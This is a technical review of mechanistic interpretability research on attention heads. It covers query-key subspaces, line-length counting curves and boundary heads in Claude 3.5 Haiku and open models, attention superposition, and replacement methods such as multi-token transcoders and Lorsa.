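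In heads with enough capacity, each component of a continuous property interacted almost only with its own counterpart, so a property of rank 4 was four separate one-dimensional matches. The experimenters had defined it as one property, but its components were independent, and the task didn't require the head to treat them as a unit. A rank of 4 therefore doesn't distinguish one four-dimensional feature from four one-dimensional ones.

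### Categories in Llama

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied the filter heads that Sharma and colleagues had found by moving queries between prompts. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each with a list of items from several categories and a request for one category. They picked the three heads that attended most selectively to the requested items. They took the query from the last token, the matching keys from items in the requested category, and the mismatching keys from the other items.

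For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, $\Delta C$ had rank 1 each time. That was close to inevitable if every query in a calculation asks for the same category. Unless queries and keys also vary together within the category, the average reduces to

$$\Delta C_{\text{fruit}} \approx \bar{\mathbf q}_{\text{fruit}}\,\big(\bar{\mathbf k}_{\text{fruit}} - \bar{\mathbf k}_{\text{other}}\big)^T,$$

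a product of two vectors, which always has rank 1. The key-side direction is simply the difference between the average fruit and the average other item. The query-side direction is the whole average query, including whatever the last token's query contains regardless of the category. So the rank says little about whether "fruit" is one-dimensional inside the head.

Within the space spanned by the five directions, keys cluster by category. The queries form a matching arrangement, separated from the keys along one axis. With 13 categories, related ones are near each other: countries with states and cities, animals with birds, and fruit with other food.

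The causal evidence comes from swapping keys. In 1,000 test prompts, the researchers chose a random item outside the requested category and exchanged its key with that of a requested item, but only within the five-dimensional subspace. Much of the attention moved to the wrong item, far more than when they used a random five-dimensional subspace. The edit changes only this head's keys, and the researchers measured attention rather than the model's answer.

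The random control is weak, though, because five random dimensions out of 128 account on average for only 4% of the difference between two scores. Some attention also stayed on the original item, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the head uses other features they haven't captured.

### Order and word identity

Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed by patching that a model can find which box holds the jam either by the position of the jam's sentence in the list or by the word "jam". Lee and colleagues looked for both signals inside individual heads. They used 3,000 prompts, each of which lists nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then asks which box holds a particular object. They kept nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

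Separating order from word identity takes some care because the correct box matches the query in both. To isolate order, the researchers asked about the same object in every prompt and shuffled the list. A match on that word can still add a single extra direction to $\Delta C$, but no more, and they tested the result on objects not used in the calculation. To isolate word identity, they copied each prompt, changed only the object in the question, and compared the keys of the correct boxes for the two questions. Those boxes are also at different positions in the list, so the word subspace may well contain some of the order signal.

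Order usually had rank 2 or 3. The queries cover nine different places, so the rank could have been as high as 8, which makes this result informative, unlike the rank of 1 for categories. A head that fits nine places into two or three dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular. This seems consistent with the blurred positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in the middle of long lists.

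Word identity usually had rank 9 or 10. The rank varied between heads, but each head's rank levelled off once the calculation included enough objects. Comparing words takes more directions than comparing places. Similarly, the duplicate-token head in GPT-2 needed a broad set of singular vectors to recognise a repeated token.

Ordinary principal component analysis of the raw queries and keys also reveals order, because order happens to lie in the directions of greatest variation. But the analysis doesn't show how many dimensions order takes up or which directions encode word identity.

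In another 1,000 test prompts, swapping either the order part or the word part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping both parts moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. The researchers ran the same kinds of swap for categories and for binding in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

### Splitting a score into named parts

Because the score is linear in the query, splitting the query into parts also splits the score. Let $P_{\text{order}}$ and $P_{\text{word}}$ be the projections onto the two query-side subspaces. Lee and colleagues take out order first, then word identity from what is left:

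$$\mathbf q_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\,\mathbf q, \qquad \mathbf q_{\text{word}} = P_{\text{word}}(\mathbf q - \mathbf q_{\text{order}}), \qquad \mathbf q_{\text{rest}} = \mathbf q - \mathbf q_{\text{order}} - \mathbf q_{\text{word}}.$$

Each part of the query contributes its dot product with the key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, to the attention score. The contribution of $\mathbf q_{\text{rest}}$ is unexplained.

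If the subspaces overlap, the overlap's contribution is assigned to whichever part comes first. For example, suppose the order direction is $(1, 0)$, the word direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the query is $(4, 3)$ and the key is $(2, 1)$. The dot product of the query and key is 11.

| Contribution to the dot product | Order projected out first | Word projected out first |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 8.0 | 2.2 |
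| Word identity | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Unexplained | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The same head appears to rely mainly on order or mainly on words, depending on the sequence. Part remains unexplained even though the two directions together span the whole space, so an unexplained part isn't always evidence of a missing feature. Lee and colleagues start with order because it has fewer dimensions.

In the example shown, the head seems to rely more on word identity than on order, though the word subspace may get more credit just because it is larger. The split also exposes errors that the attention weights can hide, such as the order part wrongly favoring Box B and the word part wrongly favoring Box A. Much of the score remains unexplained, but this matters only if the unexplained part differs between boxes.

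### The query side and the residual stream

The swaps edit only the keys, so they show that the head uses the key-side subspace. The evidence for the corresponding query-side subspace comes from the covariance and from how queries and keys line up in the plots.

A related experiment suggests that this gap can matter. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts in which boxes R, S and T each hold an object, two boxes then swap contents, and a question follows about what one of them contains. They studied a group of heads that help select which object to retrieve. They averaged the queries and the keys for each box-object pair, then used the differences between these averages to shift a query, or the keys, from one pair to another. If the heads match a pair's marker in the query with the same marker in the keys, either shift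 alone should redirect attention, and the effects of the two shifts together should cancel out.

| Edit | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Shift the keys | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Shift both | −0.12 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |

The numbers are average changes in the log ratio of attention to the new pair over attention to the original pair, so 1.20 corresponds to a ratio about 3.3 times as large. The results for Gemma matched the predictions. In Llama, shifting the keys worked, but shifting the query had no more effect than a random shift, and the two shifts didn't cancel when combined. Llama's queries must still carry information about which object the heads should attend to, since the question comes last. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that this information may be non-linear or spread over several subspaces, so that a difference between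 averages would miss it.

Their results also show that a shift in attention doesn't guarantee a different answer. In Gemma, changing only the keys at the box names redirected attention nearly as much as changing those at the objects, but hardly affected the answer, presumably because the answer is stored at the objects.

Researchers who already have a hypothesis can test it with contrastive covariance using only a few thousand prompts. The method needs no trained dictionary, so it avoids the reconstruction errors and dubious labels of SAE features. But it can only find properties that someone thought to contrast. Lee and colleagues would like a version that needs no such guidance, but they expect its results to be hard to interpret, because several components of a head may all direct attention to the same token, and the attention pattern alone would not distinguish them.

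The method also starts at the queries and keys, which the head computes from the residual stream. A key's coordinate along $v_n$ is $v_n^T W_K x_k$, the dot product of the residual stream $x_k$ at the token "peach" with the direction $W_K^T v_n$. Every feature that overlaps with this direction contributes to the coordinate, so swapping the coordinate between two keys swaps all these contributions at once. Finding which feature makes the head attend to "peach" would require editing each one separately in the residual stream.

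## When the feature is a curve: how heads compare two counts

Whether an item in a list is a fruit has only two possible answers, and a box in a list of nine has only nine possible places, but some heads have to compare quantities with many more possible values. For example, a lot of source code, email and scanned text has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model has to break the line before a word that wouldn't fit to continue the text correctly. The model receives only tokens, which vary in length and carry no character counts.

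Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the earlier lines imply a width of about 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. Haiku therefore has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of the earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. Attention heads compare the count with the width.

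### A count stored as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual vectors for each number of characters since the last newline, from 1 to 150. The averages form a winding curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance and looks like a helix in the first three. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this accuracy doesn't imply that the model stores the count along a single direction, with larger counts further out.

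The researchers also used a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once, and ten of its features respond to the count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. Usually two features are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve with only slight kinks, so the features and the curve both describe the same representation. At newline tokens, a similar curve represents the width of the line that the token ends.

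The curve is often a simpler description than a set of features. A head might compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the length of the previous line. Described in terms of features, it matches "35 to 50 characters so far" with "previous line 40 to 60 characters long", and it needs other pairs for other widths. Lindsey and colleagues raised this problem about dictionaries that split a geometric structure into pieces.

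Neighboring counts have similar vectors and more distant counts have opposed ones, but because 150 counts are packed into six dimensions, the vectors become somewhat similar again at still greater distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and show that it arises whenever many vectors that should resemble only their neighbors have to share a few dimensions.

### Comparing counts by rotation

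A toy version with a circle shows how a QK matrix can compare two counts. Give each character 3 degrees, so that a count of $n$ becomes the vector

$$c(n) = (\cos 3n^\circ,\ \sin 3n^\circ).$$

The current token carries $c(i)$, where $i$ is the number of characters so far, and the previous newline carries $c(k)$, where $k$ is the line width. If the head simply took the dot product of the two, the match would be best when the line was exactly full, which is too late to be a useful warning. Suppose instead that the QK matrix rotates the key-side vector back by 15 degrees, or five characters:

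$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos 15^\circ & \sin 15^\circ \\ -\sin 15^\circ & \cos 15^\circ \end{bmatrix}, \qquad c(i)^T W_{QK}\, c(k) = \cos\big(3^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big).$$

With a width of 52, the match is 1 at a count of 47 and $\cos 51^\circ \approx 0.63$ at a count of 30. With a width of 80, the same matrix gives the best match at a count of 75. A single rotation therefore works for every width up to 120 characters, the most that fit on this circle.

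The peak is broad, though. At counts of 42 and 52, the match is still 0.97. More dimensions can sharpen the peak. The last column of the table shows the average of this match and the match on a second circle with 12 degrees per character.

| Characters so far (width 52) | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| 42 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 52 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

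The second circle also introduces ringing, since the match is higher at 17 characters than at 30. Gurnee and colleagues see the same ringing in Haiku's heads and point out that the softmax makes it mostly harmless. If the head multiplies the match by 10, a drop in the match from 1 to 0.5 lowers the newline's score by 5, which reduces its attention relative to any other token by a factor of about 150.

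A circle is convenient because a rotation moves every point along it by the same amount. For most winding curves, no matrix can do this. Haiku's count curve seems close enough to a combination of circles for a rotation to work. Sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the directions that explain the most variance.

If the query and key each held their count as a plain number along one direction, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. It would depend on the size of the counts, not on the difference between them. For a width of 52, the score would be 2,444 at a count of 47 and would keep rising as the count passed 52. For a width of 80, the score at a count of 47 would be higher, at 3,760, even though the line still has 33 characters left.

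Gurnee and colleagues use this argument to explain why the model needs more than one dimension. The argument is slightly too strong if the query and the newline's key also contain constants, because the head can then multiply the count by one constant and the width by the other to compute $i - k$. That would let its attention rise as the line fills up, but not peak at a chosen distance from the end.

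Their other reason is that keeping 150 counts distinguishable along one direction would require very long vectors for the large counts, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length before a head could read them. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and differ in direction.

### Several heads with different offsets

The toy head with an offset of five characters has the same match, 0.97, whether zero or ten characters are left. A second head with an offset of 15 characters has a match of 0.71 when zero are left and 0.97 when ten are left, so the two heads together can distinguish the cases.

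Haiku has several such heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. After finding the first, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. They occur at several layers, usually in sets of about three with different offsets. In three heads that the researchers plotted, attention to the previous newline peaks at different distances from the end of the line, and the peaks overlap. One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but the sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which all the distances are well separated.

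In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This makes the final decision easy, because a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

### The evidence in Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work out the mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. An attribution graph then showed strong edges from the previous newline to the predicted one. In QK attribution on the heads involved, the top features on the query and key sides were the pair mentioned above. These results suggested the mechanism but didn't test it.

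To get further evidence from the weights, the researchers trained one probe for each possible count and one for each possible line width, which gave two sets of 150 directions. They multiplied the count directions by a head's $W_Q$ and the width directions by its $W_K$, and compared the results.

| Where they compared the directions | Highest cosine similarity | Where count and width match best |
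|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | About 0.25 | Width equal to the count |
| After a boundary head's query and key weights | About 1 | Width slightly larger than the count |
| After a random head's weights, same layer | Almost no structure | No clear match |

The random head is a useful control because it reads the same residual stream, so the comparison shows that the close match comes from the boundary head's weights and isn't already present in the stream. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the comparison doesn't show how large this match is relative to the other terms in the head's score. The plots of attention against characters remaining help with this because they show attention on actual text, and they agree with the offsets found in the weights. They are still observations, made without editing the features.

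The researchers ran two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. In the first, they removed the count subspace from the residual stream at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline but had little effect on other tokens. They used a random subspace of the same size for comparison.

In the second, they changed the count in the aluminum example. If $\mu_c$ is the average residual vector at a count of $c$, the edited vector is

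$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They made this swap at the last token in three adjacent early layers, and made a matching change at the token before it to keep the two counts consistent. Editing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line, which is good evidence that the line break depends on the curve. But neither intervention tests attention directly, because the researchers measured the model's predictions.

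### Strings that mislead the count

The remaining experiment measures attention in the heads that supply the counts. In the first layer, each of these heads attends only to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The weight left on the newline indicates how long the line is so far. One head attends only to the newline for about four tokens, and others switch at different points. The heads' OV circuits convert these attention weights into an estimated character count, using an average of about four characters per token and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

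The model seems to measure line width in a similar way, using heads that attend from each newline to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that one of these heads also connects the pieces of split words and years. How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines is still unknown.

In files that record code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where it might make sense to restart a line's count, and these heads attend from a newline to "@@" instead of to the previous newline. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the string would also draw attention away from the previous newline in ordinary prose. They inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the line length. The heads then attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

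They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. The probability of a newline was originally 0.79, and most strings reduced it only moderately. The few that had a large effect were mostly delimiters or pieces of code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the newline's probability more. "@@" had a similar effect when a question explicitly asked the model to compare two lengths. The model's answer then depended on how much text followed the "@@".

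This is the only test in which the researchers changed something and measured the effect on attention. It confirms a prediction about the heads that measure lines, but the researchers edited the text rather than a feature, and the test doesn't involve the boundary heads' rotation. A direct test of the rotation would change the count only in a boundary head's query and check whether the head's attention to the newline rises and falls as predicted. Kamath and colleagues made this kind of edit when they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of Haiku's concordance and discordance heads.

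### The counting curve in open models

The curve itself has turned up in many other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in models reading text wrapped to 150 characters and checked how often each model predicted the line breaks.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 79% |
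| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |

Size evidently isn't the deciding factor, since the largest GPT-2 has about four times as many parameters as Pythia-410M but predicts far fewer line breaks. This may be because GPT-2's training data contained less text of this kind. The models that do well represent the count on a smooth curve, and SAEs for Gemma and Llama contain features that peak at particular counts, as in Haiku. But three dimensions hold most of the curve, compared with six in Haiku, and the count is easiest to read in somewhat later layers than in Haiku.

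In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters. This is close to the width of the test lines, so the period may reflect the range of counts in the averages more than a fixed property of the model. T-Tech tested only one line width, and examined the residual stream but not how any head uses the curve.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, add causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They also trained a small add-on to the model to push the counts towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

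However, when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come through other directions in the residual stream, which later layers also read. So the heads may use more than the curve, even when it looks clean in three dimensions.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari found that a small transformer trained from scratch develops the curve at the same time as it learns to break lines accurately. Removing the count subspace has no effect early in training but does more damage as the curve takes shape.

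### Rotation and other quantities in open models

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) describe the closest match to the boundary heads, three "countdown heads" in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length. They used prompts with random strings of 5 to 49 characters. The keys at the end of an earlier string trace a curve as its length varies, and the queries inside the next string trace a similar curve as the position advances. In two of the heads, a query is most similar to the key whose length equals its position. In the third, the match is slightly shifted, so earlier positions match longer lengths. The similarities also show ringing.

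The three heads share one set of keys, so any difference in their offsets must come from their query weights. The evidence for the rotation again comes from comparing queries with keys, this time recorded while the model runs, rather than from editing either curve.

These heads are useful well beyond one task. Dunefsky and colleagues built a probe from the heads' output and ran it on ordinary text, where it responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, tweets and aligned table cells. In most of these cases, the text doesn't state the length, so the model has to infer it. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so these show a range of uses but not how common each one is.

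Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether other ordered quantities have the same geometry. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python is indented, a token's row and column in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. For each quantity, they averaged the residual vectors at each value, as Gurnee and colleagues had done for counts.

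They also calculated a "twist score" for each head. They measured the distances between all pairs of averages, once in the residual stream and once after multiplying by the head's $W_Q$. The score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is high if the head rearranges the values.

| Quantity | Components needed for 90% of variance | Highest twist, Gemma models | Highest twist, Qwen |
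|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.72 |

Table columns, like brackets, needed only one component. In Qwen, the heads with the most twist kept indentation levels roughly in order, but not orders of magnitude. Ordered quantities therefore do not always form a neat curve, even when a probe can read them.

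Some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only the average for depth 0 is clearly different. One component may explain most of the variance simply because it captures a yes-or-no feature, whether a token is inside any bracket.

The twist score isn't a good test for boundary heads either. The toy head that compares counts perfectly would have a twist score of zero, because a pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged. A boundary head works because its queries line up with keys for a second quantity, but Bassi and Tomar examined only the query side. When they swapped the three main dimensions between tokens with different values, a probe's accuracy fell sharply, while swapping random dimensions hardly affected it. As they acknowledge, this shows where the information is but not whether the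 model's behavior depends on it.

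## Training a simpler stand-in for the attention layer

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets to compute exactly how many characters are left on a line. No single head can do this, so explaining only one would miss how they work together. If other behaviors also depend on several heads, a single head may be the wrong thing to explain. Some researchers therefore train a set of simpler units to do an attention layer's job, and then explain those units.

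SAE features have a related problem. An SAE trained on the residual stream learns to reconstruct the whole stream, most of which a given head never reads. Its training also treats errors of the same size alike, even though the softmax can make their effects on the attention weights very different. Suppose a head's scores for three positions are 4, 2 and −2, which gives weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. An error that lowers the last score to −6 changes no weight by more than about 0.002. An equally large error that lowers the first score to 0 reduces that position's weight from 0.88 to 0.12.

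### Can several heads share one behavior?

Some heads are polysemantic, meaning they carry out several unrelated behaviors. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also complete acronyms. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one behavior can be spread over several heads, so that no single head shows it clearly.

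The hypothesis started with a toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". A second rule might predict 5 when 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2. A single head could attend to 0 from either token, but its OV circuit would copy the same vector both times, so the head couldn't predict 4 in one case and 5 in the other. When a model had more of these conflicting rules than heads, it spread each rule over at least two heads.

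Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can follow a large number of such rules perfectly. The first head always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had appeared, so at token 1 it raises the score of 4. If the text has no 0, the second head also attends to the current token and lowers the score of 4 by the same amount. If the text has a 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing, so the first head's prediction does not change.

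The second head attends to 0 to stop cancelling the first head, though its attention pattern would suggest that it fetches something from there. The roles of heads in trained models aren't this distinct, but the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example.

Anthropic published another toy model in January 2024. It starts with five attention behaviors, each with a sparse attention pattern and a sparse OV circuit, and learns a matrix that mixes them into two heads. The five behaviors settled into a regular geometric arrangement, much like features packed into too few dimensions. This mostly didn't happen when the OV circuits were dense. The experimenters supplied the five patterns and let the model mix them directly, so the result shows that sharing heads can be efficient, but not that queries and keys could produce the mixed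 patterns.

### Rebuilding the attention pattern

In 2024, researchers trained two dictionaries on each of three layers of GPT-2 small, mainly to reproduce the layer's attention patterns. Both dictionaries read the residual stream. One uses a few of its 2,400 features to produce the queries for all the heads in the layer, and the other does the same for the keys. The main loss term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting attention pattern and the true one, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two smaller terms keep the queries and keys close to the originals.

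Each dictionary used only 14 to 20 features at a time. Dictionaries trained just to reproduce the queries and keys needed around 16,000 features to produce comparably good attention patterns, although the researchers did little to tune them. Much of the information in queries and keys therefore seems to have little effect on where the heads attend.

This still leaves a very large number of possible feature pairs. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, there are about 69 million. In a second round of training, the researchers gave each pair an adjustable mask $m^h_{ij}$ and computed the score of head $h$ as

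$$s_h(q,k) \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, c_j\, M^h_{ij}\, m^h_{ij},$$

where $M^h_{ij}$ is how strongly query feature $i$ matches key feature $j$ in that head. This is the familiar sum over feature pairs with a switch on every term. The loss again compares attention patterns, with a penalty for every mask that isn't zero. Depending on the layer, 25,000 to 51,000 pairs survived, which is less than 0.1%.

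A mask trained on attention patterns can remove a feature pair with a large $M^h_{ij}$ if the two features never occur together, or if the pair raises all the attention scores equally. Ranking pairs by their weights would place such a pair near the top in both cases.

To test the result, the researchers inserted the rebuilt patterns into GPT-2 and recovered almost all of its performance. This is limited evidence, because removing a layer's patterns altogether did the model little harm. The pairs of query and key features are more informative. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the pair that contributed most to a name mover's attention to names also contributed most in a head that suppresses copying. The key feature in this pair was active on names. Another query feature, active on titles that usually precede a name, matched the same key feature. GPT-2 may have so many name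 movers partly because there are several reasons to attend to a name.

One query feature was active on a large share of tokens, and the texts that activated it most had no obvious theme. In the masked table, one of its strongest links, which affected several heads, was to a key feature active only on the marker at the start of the text. The query feature may therefore cause heads to attend to the first token when there is nothing useful to fetch elsewhere. If so, constant biases are not the only cause of attention sinks.

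Between 80% and 95% of the features were never active after training, and the researchers could not make sense of many of the remaining pairs. The table also grows with the square of the dictionary size, which could be a problem in larger models.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described preliminary work on a version without a mask, which they call QK diagonalization. Query feature $i$ can interact only with key feature $i$, so the score is a single sum, $\sum_i a_i c_i$. They trained it to minimise the squared error in the attention pattern, with penalties on the feature activations.

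It was hard to train a stand-in that matched the attention patterns well without using many features at once. About 1,000 features performed nearly all the induction, however many features the stand-in was allowed. These features often did more than match an exact token. For example, one handled induction on surnames, and another handled induction on syllables in words that start with C or K.

The researchers suspect that the design is the problem and have moved on to features with several dimensions. The GPT-2 results also support this suspicion, because several query features shared one key feature for names, which a strict one-to-one pairing has to represent several times.

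### Keeping the patterns and learning what moves along them

Jermyn and colleagues made more progress with multi-token transcoders, which take the original attention patterns as given. Each feature has an encoder that detects something at the position a head reads from, and a decoder that writes a fixed direction at the position that is reading. In between, the feature moves along its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns:

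$$\text{output at } t = \sum_i d_i \sum_s \Big(\sum_h \ell_{ih}\, A^h_{t,s}\Big)\, a_i(x_s).$$

Here $a_i(x_s)$ is the feature's strength at position $s$, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $A^h_{t,s}$ is the attention weight of head $h$. The numbers $\ell_{ih}$ are also called head loadings. They are learned and are the same for every text, unlike the loadings in an attribution graph. The loss is the squared error in either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the layer, plus sparsity penalties.

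Many of the 100,000 features on an 18-layer model had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads and often had nearly identical loadings.

Jermyn and colleagues also used these transcoders to test for attention superposition. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. They consider this moderate evidence for superposition. Some drop in performance was inevitable, since a mixture of heads can always fit at least as well as one head, but the less coherent features are harder to explain that way.

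In a further comparison, the features came from an ordinary SAE, and only the part that moves them through single heads was trained. The results were harder to interpret, often broad or polysemantic. Except when very few features were active, they also fit no better than features trained for the purpose, and sometimes much worse. This supports the worry that residual-stream SAEs aren't well suited to explaining attention.

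The evidence for behaviors spread across layers is less convincing. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. But both layers compute their values from the same residual stream, and anything that stays in the stream between them can appear in both. The joint SAE should therefore need somewhat fewer active features even if the heads in the two layers had unrelated functions.

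Multi-token transcoders explain what information an attention layer moves and along which attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues stress that these transcoders can't explain why the heads attend where they do, because the patterns come directly from the original model.

### Thousands of small heads

A full replacement has to compute its own attention. Jermyn and colleagues first tried this with a wide attention layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output. To keep its heads simple, they proposed a penalty for each head of

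$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The limits on $\beta$ make the penalty split unrelated behaviors into separate heads but keep a connected behavior in one head. Suppose two unrelated skip-trigrams each need one singular pair of strength 1 in both matrices. With $\beta = 0.75$, the penalty is $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ if a single head handles both and 2 if each has its own head, so it favors splitting them. Now suppose an induction behavior matches tokens in two dimensions and copies two dimensions regardless of which dimension matched. The penalty for one head is again 2.8, but splitting the behavior into heads with one dimension on each side takes four heads and raises the penalty to 4, so it stays whole. The researchers found some heads that seemed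 to do induction, but they couldn't get the layer to train well.

A forum post, *Gated Attention Blocks*, tried a similar approach on the toy skip-trigrams and obtained one head per rule. He and colleagues then made it work in real language models with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). The loss is just the squared error in the attention layer's output. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction, so its output at position $i$ is a single number,

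$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v^T x_j),$$

multiplied by the direction it writes. Only the heads with the largest values of $z_i$ contribute at each token.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

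The last row shows a compromise. Ideally, each small head would also match only one direction at the query with one at the key, but the error rose sharply when He and colleagues reduced the number of query and key dimensions. They therefore kept the original number and made each group of 64 or 128 heads share its query and key weights. All the heads in a group have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they copy. He and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is almost an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint, and that sharing weights raises doubts about whether the heads in it can be understood separately.

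Many of the small heads nevertheless have specific functions. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". Its query-side features represent the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and its key-side features represent an earlier "you" that came right after the same token. Two of the original induction heads share this behavior about equally.

About a quarter of Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads in this way, which He and colleagues count as evidence for attention superposition. But duplication among the original heads would give a similar result, because if two of them do the same job, a single Lorsa head that learns that job will match both.

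He and colleagues studied sums such as "36+62=" in Llama. Three small heads bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other heads do the same for 62. The heads retrieve each number by responding to overlapping sets of numbers, which shows how a stand-in can separate components that an ordinary head would combine.

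To find the heads involved in a task, He and colleagues tested what each small head contributes to the answer. They removed the head's output and let the effect pass through the MLP layers but not through other attention heads. In a separate test of how well a language model could describe Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia, Lorsa heads did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. In the 2026 conference version, He and colleagues also report induction heads that match characters within tokens.

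### The same output for a different reason

A stand-in can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the same way. Suppose a text mentions "Sally" twice and the value vectors at the two mentions are identical. The original head gives each mention a weight of 0.45, while the stand-in gives the first 0 and the second 0.9. Their outputs are the same, but an explanation of why the stand-in attends more to the second "Sally" would be wrong for the original.

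| Method | Trained to reproduce | Where its attention patterns come from |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key dictionaries | Attention pattern | Its own features |
| QK diagonalization | Attention pattern | Its own features |
| Multi-token transcoders | Output or residual stream | The original heads |
| Lorsa | Output | Its own query and key weights |

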